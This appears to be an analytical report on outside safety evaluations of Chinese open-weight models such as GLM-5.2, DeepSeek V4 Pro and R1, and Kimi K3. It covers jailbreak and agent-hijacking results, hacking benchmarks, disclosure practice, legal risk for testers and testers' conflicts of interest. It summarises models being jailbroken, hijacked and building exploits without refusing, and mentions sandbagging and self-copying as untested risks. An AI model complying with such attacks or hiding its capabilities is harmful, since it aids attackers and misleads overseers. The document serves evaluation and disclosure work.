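None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that keeps generating new attacks tailored to a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models. This test covered only one malicious task, hidden in one place, so CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hijacking, safeguards or hacking.

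CAISI's safeguard results show how little a refusal test can reveal about an agent. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI then gave the model ten tasks that required building working exploits for known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. GLM-5.2 never refused, in sessions of up to 300 messages. Security researchers do this work too, so Z.ai may have meant the model to help with it, but an attacker who leaves out the malicious purpose gets the same help.

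### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

In May 2026, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind the US frontier. The report's nine benchmarks all measure capabilities. None tests refusals, jailbreaks or hijacking, so the report isn't evidence that V4 Pro is safe or unsafe in those respects. The evidence about the model's refusals that month came from FAR.AI, which jailbroke it almost every time. CAISI did test V4's safeguards for comparison in its July report on GLM-5.2.

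To calculate the gap, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI found the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then estimated that the best US model had reached the same ability as V4 Pro about eight months earlier, when OpenAI released GPT-5.

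On CAISI's scale, a model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

| Benchmark | Area | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |
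| PortBench, not public | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Three mathematics tests | Mathematics | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |

The single figure of eight months does not show how much V4 Pro's relative performance varied by area. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics but trailed it by 14 points in hacking, the area that matters most for safety. CAISI's formula assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model, which is inconsistent with these scores.

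### Objections to CAISI's choices

One objection to the eight-month figure is that CAISI may have picked tests on which DeepSeek does badly. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looks about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results.

This rules out one kind of bias, but a set of tests chosen in advance can still favour one side. CAISI gave each of the five areas equal weight, so the one abstract reasoning test in the table counted as much as all the mathematics tests together. Dropping it would probably have narrowed the gap. The set can also change between reports. CAISI's July report lists no abstract reasoning test and adds a new hacking benchmark.

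DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks deserves at least as much suspicion. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 or 17 points on the two benchmarks CAISI considers uncontaminated by training data, but by only five on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test. One would expect this pattern if a developer had tuned its model to public tests, though the tests also measure different skills. CAISI makes the stronger argument, though its weighting is the weakest part of it.

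The choice of comparison models is harder to defend. All four US models in the September 2025 evaluation came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and CAISI's announcement gives no criteria for choosing them. In Cisco's test, Meta's Llama 3.1 did almost as badly as R1, so a broader selection might have produced a worse figure for "U.S. models".

CAISI's stated rule for its 2026 cost comparison excluded US models that scored significantly worse than DeepSeek's V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. This left only GPT-5.4 mini, and V4 Pro was cheaper than it on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025, CAISI had found a US model 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best. The two results suggest that CAISI's method doesn't always produce the same winner.

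In the July 2026 safeguard tests, CAISI ran the US models with the filters that ordinary customers get, and the Chinese models without any. That is the right comparison for a business that plans to run GLM-5.2 on its own computers. But it is weak evidence about the apps and APIs that the Chinese companies run, and CAISI warns that tests of those services could give different results.

### Hacking ability: the UK comparison and Kimi K3

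AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives a smaller gap than CAISI's eight months. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each, and on a set of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The main range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

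On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before. In 2025, AISI measured gaps of six to ten months. On the cyber range, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best hacking models even then. AISI's headline range of "4 to 7 months" therefore understates V4 Pro's gap on long attacks.

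AISI's results are compatible with CAISI's. CAISI's eight-month figure covers five areas, while AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about anything else. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, and CAISI also rated its hacking ability close to that model's, although the tests differed. On AISI's cyber range, GLM-5.2 came closest to the older Opus 4.5.

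AISI believes it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't adjust its setup for them. Refusals barely interfered with the testing. V4 Pro occasionally refused a short task, but AISI got past this by asking again.

The cost of a test also indicates what an attack might cost. At list prices, one full attempt at the cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would make up for some of V4 Pro's weakness if they fail for different reasons.

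The two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week later, before the date by which Moonshot planned to publish the weights. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes conclude that it can attack small and poorly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it initial access. But the range has no defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms. With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

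On the exploit-building benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in an average of 20. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% on the same benchmark in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, and the joint assessment doesn't explain the difference. Scores from separate reports are safer to compare when the gap between them is large.

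Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

### Biology, autonomy and deception

The best-known outside claim about DeepSeek and biology came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said in February 2025 that a DeepSeek model had done worse than any other in his company's tests for producing rare information about biological weapons. Anthropic published no questions, scores or scoring rules, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the answers were accurate or how far behind the other models DeepSeek was. The claim may well be true, since other tests that year found R1's refusals weak, but readers can't give it the weight of a published result.

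In its later GLM-5.2 report, CAISI found that the model answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models did, but less often than the other Chinese models in the test. FAR.AI found that V4 Pro refused every plain request about weapons, so a model can turn down an obviously dangerous request and still answer many sensitive ones. CAISI scored whether the models answered and how much detail they gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions would have looked dangerous.

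METR has continued its autonomy tests on Chinese models, and in June 2025 it found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models could do about as much on their own as leading models from late 2024. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, covered hacking, software, science, mathematics and political censorship. CAISI reported no tests of biology safeguards, jailbreaks or hijacking.

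Deception has had less attention. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) examined misalignment, honesty and Kimi K3's awareness that it was being tested, among other subjects. The audit compared the model on Moonshot's own service, where reasoning was on and a filter was active, to a copy hosted elsewhere with reasoning off and no filter. Because the host, reasoning setting and filter all differed, any of the three could explain a difference in results.

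None of the evaluations of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models described here measures whether a person with the model's help could do laboratory work that they couldn't do alone, or tests chemical, radiological or nuclear knowledge in depth. METR included self-copying skills in its tests, but it published the R1 results in March 2025, and the 2026 government reports on newer models don't cover self-copying. Sandbagging also remains largely unexamined, so every low score above is weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability tested.

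Some of this work may exist unpublished. AISI tested open-weight models throughout 2025 and made its first public comparison only in July 2026.

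## Reporting findings: disclosure, legal risk and conflicts of interest

Unlike AISI, other outside testers often publish within days of a model's release. By then they may have dangerous answers from the model that reveal a fault its developer doesn't yet know about.

### Storing the output and telling the developer

A tester should keep as little hazardous output as possible. Once someone has scored and checked an answer, the tester can usually delete the text, or encrypt it and limit who has the key. If the judge model that scores the answers runs on another company's service, the tester sends that company every dangerous answer and may lose the account. Running the judge on the tester's own computer avoids this.

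Testers shouldn't create some kinds of output at all. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues warn in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that deliberately generating certain content can be illegal in some jurisdictions even during a safety test, particularly with image and video models. They also expect a tester who finds other people's private data to stop, report it immediately and delete every copy.

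The next step is to tell the developer. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) describes a standard form for this, the AI Flaw Report. The form has fields for the system, the time of the test, the fault, how to reproduce it, the policy it violates, and labels that help the developer decide what to fix first. If the fault lies in the model's answers, the paper recommends adding how often it appears. The LessWrong post on Grok 4 didn't include the number of attempts, so a developer couldn't have calculated that frequency from it.

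For a closed model, the developer is the obvious recipient of a flaw report. For an open-weight model such as R1, cloud companies and app developers that run their own copies also need the report. Developers of similar models may need it too, because similar models often share the same flaws. According to Longpre and Appel, many researchers either report nothing or tell only one developer.

Testers usually agree to keep the details confidential for a fixed period, often 90 days, a custom from software security. A hosted model may need less time. For example, xAI added its first filters to Grok 4 within a week of launch. If a model's weights are open, the developer can improve its own service and its next model, but it can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

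### Withholding attacks without preventing replication

To repeat a test, another team needs the model version, date, settings, number of requests and attempts, scoring rule and complete results, including failures. It also needs the requests and attacks themselves, some of which would help criminals as much as researchers. However, this risk explains few of the omissions in the tests described earlier.

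| Tester | Missing details | Danger in publishing them |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Which 50 requests, attempts per request, copy of R1 | Little; the requests come from a public set |
| SplxAI | Basic system prompt, scoring rules | Little |
| Holistic AI | Prompts, test dates, any system prompt | Some for the jailbreaks, little for the rest |
| CrowdStrike | 50 coding tasks, judge's instructions, most of the rates | Little; the tasks were for ordinary programs |
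| Struppek and colleagues | Number of requests, judge model | Little |

The tester can publish everything except the working attacks and harmful answers, and share those in a separate file with the developer and with a government institute or a few researchers who agree to repeat the test. In the public report, the tester prints the file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing even one character of the file would change the code, so anyone who receives the file later can confirm that the tester hasn't altered it since the report came out.

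With Grok 4, a tester could have published the results and the hash on 11 July 2025 and considered releasing the file 90 days later, on 9 October. If the tester had withheld the whole report until then, the public would not have had it during the weeks when xAI had published no model card.

A matching hash doesn't show that the file includes every failed attempt, and readers still have to trust whoever repeated the test. If an attack keeps working on weights that anyone can download, the tester may never be able to release it.

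CrowdStrike shared its first findings exclusively with the Washington Post in September 2025, according to OODA Loop, but did not publish its method until it released its own report in November. For about two months, readers had little means of checking the alarming percentages it had reported.

### Terms of service and computer-misuse law

A tester who jailbreaks a closed model usually breaks the developer's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other companies prohibited much of this work. The companies could close a researcher's account without giving a reason or considering an appeal.

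Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did this most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its images copied existing work. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees. The team withheld details of most other cases to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't tell how common suspensions were. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

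Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation or goes beyond what it authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. It is unclear how either law applies to jailbreaking a chatbot. When OpenAI tried to have the New York Times's lawsuit dismissed, it argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

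Someone who runs R1 on their own computer avoids most of these problems, because there is no account to lose and no company server to access. According to Longpre and colleagues, this is one reason so much research has used models with downloadable weights. As a result, closed models, whose safeguards outsiders most need permission to test, may get less scrutiny. Open-weight models can still come with legal restrictions. The licence for Meta's Llama 2, for example, ended a user's rights if they used the model's output in intellectual property litigation.

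### Proposals to protect testers

Longpre and colleagues asked developers in 2024 to make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who followed its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the computer fraud law, make no claim under the copyright law, and waive any terms of service that forbade the research. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an open appeals process, and restore any account it suspended by mistake.

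The proposal bases legal protection on what someone did, judged afterwards, rather than on who they are, to stop criminals from gaining protection by claiming to be researchers. Someone who published a dangerous attack without warning the developer would lose the protection. Longpre and colleagues also insist that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies.

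This protects testers better from lawsuits than from being blocked. A court can review a tester's conduct afterwards, but a company has to decide quickly whether to block someone requesting weapons instructions. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for their access. That would help academics but could exclude people like the anonymous LessWrong author. Companies could also choose only a few friendly partners.

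The proposal also leaves researchers exposed to criminal charges, because a company's promise not to sue doesn't bind prosecutors. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic safety research after reading a draft of the proposal, though the scope remained unclear.

Besides the standard report, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors, calls for legal protection, rewards for reporting safety problems, and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The centre would send each report to the affected developers, hosting services and government agencies, and set a date for informing the public. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre complains that testers currently either email the developer and hear nothing more or shame the company on social media, and that neither ensures that the flaw is fixed.

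A central body would be especially useful for open-weight models, where no single company can contact every operator. But it would also hold unpatched attacks on many systems, making it an attractive target for thieves. Some contributors to the proposal also have an interest in it, as Longpre and Appel recommend reporting platforms from HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Humane Intelligence, and people from all three organisations helped write the paper. People from Google and Microsoft also contributed, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek did.

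### What testers can rely on in 2026

HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbour for AI research on 20 January. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if third parties sue them over authorised work. It does not protect researchers who test the systems of companies that haven't adopted it.

The US Department of Justice has said since 2022 that it should not charge people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's legal chief, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). For example, getting a chatbot to write propaganda may not count as finding a security flaw. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing researchers.

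Developers' own programmes cover part of the gap. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March, which accepts reports of serious safety risks that aren't security flaws. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that the bounty excludes general jailbreaks with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact. A separate OpenAI programme rewards people who find ways around its biology safeguards, but OpenAI selects the participants and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A tester who wants to publish an attack success rate would have to check whether the agreement allows it.

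Anthropic's disclosure policy limits researchers to doing the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. That suits someone reporting a single hole in a computer system, but not someone measuring a refusal rate, which requires hundreds of attempts. Researchers must also avoid disclosing a vulnerability to third parties or the public without "notice" from the company, although Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks such policies, Anthropic's 2026 usage policy adds a verification programme that cybersecurity researchers can apply to join. The company can still suspend or terminate access.

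Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every nine or ten appeals. The figures cover all users, so they don't show how researchers fared.

These measures improve on 2024, but they mostly protect people who work within a developer's programme. Someone who tests a closed model without permission and publishes an unflattering score still depends largely on the developer choosing not to act against them.

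### Who gains from a bad result

Most organisations that tested these models stood to gain from finding faults. Security vendors can answer that the tests would not have happened without that incentive. They already have automated attack tools, staff who know how to use them, and customers asking whether a new model is safe. Cisco tested R1 in the month of its release, and SplxAI published its Grok 4 results five days after launch, while CAISI's comparison came out eight months after R1.

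Longpre and colleagues point out that developers also have an interest in the result when they choose and pay their own testers. An outside vendor can at least publish without the developer's approval. But vendors work quickly for commercial reasons, which also give them an incentive to seek alarming headlines, so their measurements deserve more trust than their explanations.

Cisco's post on R1 recommended "third-party guardrails", which Cisco sells, and compared its test method to the one in its AI Defense product. Cisco therefore had a reason to make every model look unsafe, but no obvious reason to favour OpenAI's o1-preview over R1. It also published poor results for Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. The large gap between R1 and o1-preview thus remains credible despite the conflict of interest. The exact figure of 100% is less certain, as is the suggestion that cheap training weakened R1.

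SplxAI announced that it had "tested and fixed" Grok 4 and credited its Prompt Hardening tool. An ordinary system prompt produced most of the gain, according to SplxAI's own figures, and the tool contributed between 1% and 12% of it, depending on the measure. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake* described the tool's safety and security gains as marginal. The effect of the basic prompt is the most credible result in the study, because it weakens the case for buying SplxAI's product.

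CrowdStrike, another security vendor, published only a few of its 121 rates, so it could have picked the most alarming ones. That possibility gives less reason to doubt the Islamic State result than the Tibet one.

CAISI's interest is political rather than commercial. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. When CAISI announced its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also chose its US comparison models from only two companies.

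The jailbreak gap between those models and DeepSeek's is too large for political framing to explain, and CAISI gave both groups the same kind of test. Its hijacking ratio is harder to assess because the announcement doesn't include the underlying rates. Political judgement is most likely to have affected the finding that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models, because someone had to decide which statements to test and which were misleading. But CAISI does publish results that don't suit its government, since it reported in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its US rival on most benchmarks.

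Rival developers gain customers when a competitor looks unsafe. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei gave no data for his claim about DeepSeek and biological weapons, so the claim was a good reason for others to run a test but can't replace one. People could check the examples of Grok 4 consulting Musk's opinions for themselves, so it matters much less that Samuel Marks worked at Anthropic.

An anonymous individual usually has no product to sell, but also has no institution to investigate complaints or correct mistakes. Readers also can't rule out that the person works for a competitor. The central claim of the LessWrong post is still credible because other users could try similar requests that week and xAI soon added filters. The claim that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards has less support, since Holistic AI found that the model handled most direct requests safely.

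When testers with opposing interests get similar results, bias is less likely to explain them. For R1, the most useful comparison is with DeepSeek's own tests.

### How DeepSeek responded

DeepSeek appears to have published no direct reply to Cisco or CAISI. After CrowdStrike's first results, Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek had "yet to officially respond", and the company didn't reply to the reporter Eva Fu about the later report either. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 DeepSeek also didn't respond to questions on a matter outside safety testing, researchers' claim that code in its chatbot's login page was linked to a Chinese state-owned telecommunications company.

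DeepSeek's fullest response was its *Nature* paper of September 2025, eight months after R1's release. The supplement describes a two-step risk control system. A program first checks each user's message against a keyword list. If it finds a match, DeepSeek's V3 model reviews the conversation against a set of safety rules, and the service can withdraw the answer.

DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this system. It wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English on 28 subjects, then combined them with 2,232 jailbreak templates. DeepSeek used GPT-4o to grade the answers and reports that, in a sample, the grades matched human grades more than 95% of the time. The table gives the share of unsafe answers, which for HarmBench is 100% minus DeepSeek's safety scores.

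| Test | R1 alone | R1 with risk control | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 22.0% | 9.0% | 10.7% |
| With jailbreaks | 85.9% | 4.3% | 30.4% | 12.1% | 26.2% |
| HarmBench | 65.0% | 10.7% | 27.3% | 16.0% | 16.7% |

DeepSeek describes R1 as roughly level with GPT-4o on safety. That matches the results on plain questions and on a test in 50 languages, where R1 without added filters had a safety score of 74.2% and GPT-4o had 75.2%. It doesn't match the jailbreak results, where R1's rate of unsafe responses was nearly three times GPT-4o's. DeepSeek tested the other companies' models with any filters their services used, so it was comparing R1 without filters to protected rivals. That is still the relevant comparison for someone choosing between a downloaded copy of R1 and a commercial service.

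DeepSeek's own jailbreak result supports Cisco's main finding, even though DeepSeek had the strongest reason to want a low rate. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because DeepSeek used fixed templates while Cisco's program searched for an attack that worked. Both tests show that R1 on its own was easy to jailbreak, and much easier than OpenAI's reasoning models.

Some of DeepSeek's explanations are more favourable than its data justify. It attributes R1's poor HarmBench result, with 65% of responses unsafe, to requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics. These make up a quarter of HarmBench's text requests, so if DeepSeek used the full text set, they could account for at most 25 of those 65 percentage points. When DeepSeek hid R1's written reasoning, the unsafe share fell to 42%, still more than the copyright requests could explain.

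DeepSeek also claims that R1 handles questions about illegal behaviour "exceptionally well". With risk control running, 6.6% of those answers were unsafe, the lowest rate among its four categories. Without it, the rate was 28.9%, the second highest. Security Boulevard notes that DeepSeek advised developers who use the open model to add comparable protection.

The supplement's safety tests cover neither insecure code nor agents, so they don't settle CrowdStrike's claims or CAISI's hijacking result. The supplement also reports no dangerous capability evaluations. DeepSeek may have done some. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* cites a person familiar with such internal tests. The newspaper adds that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, don't announce the details of these evaluations.
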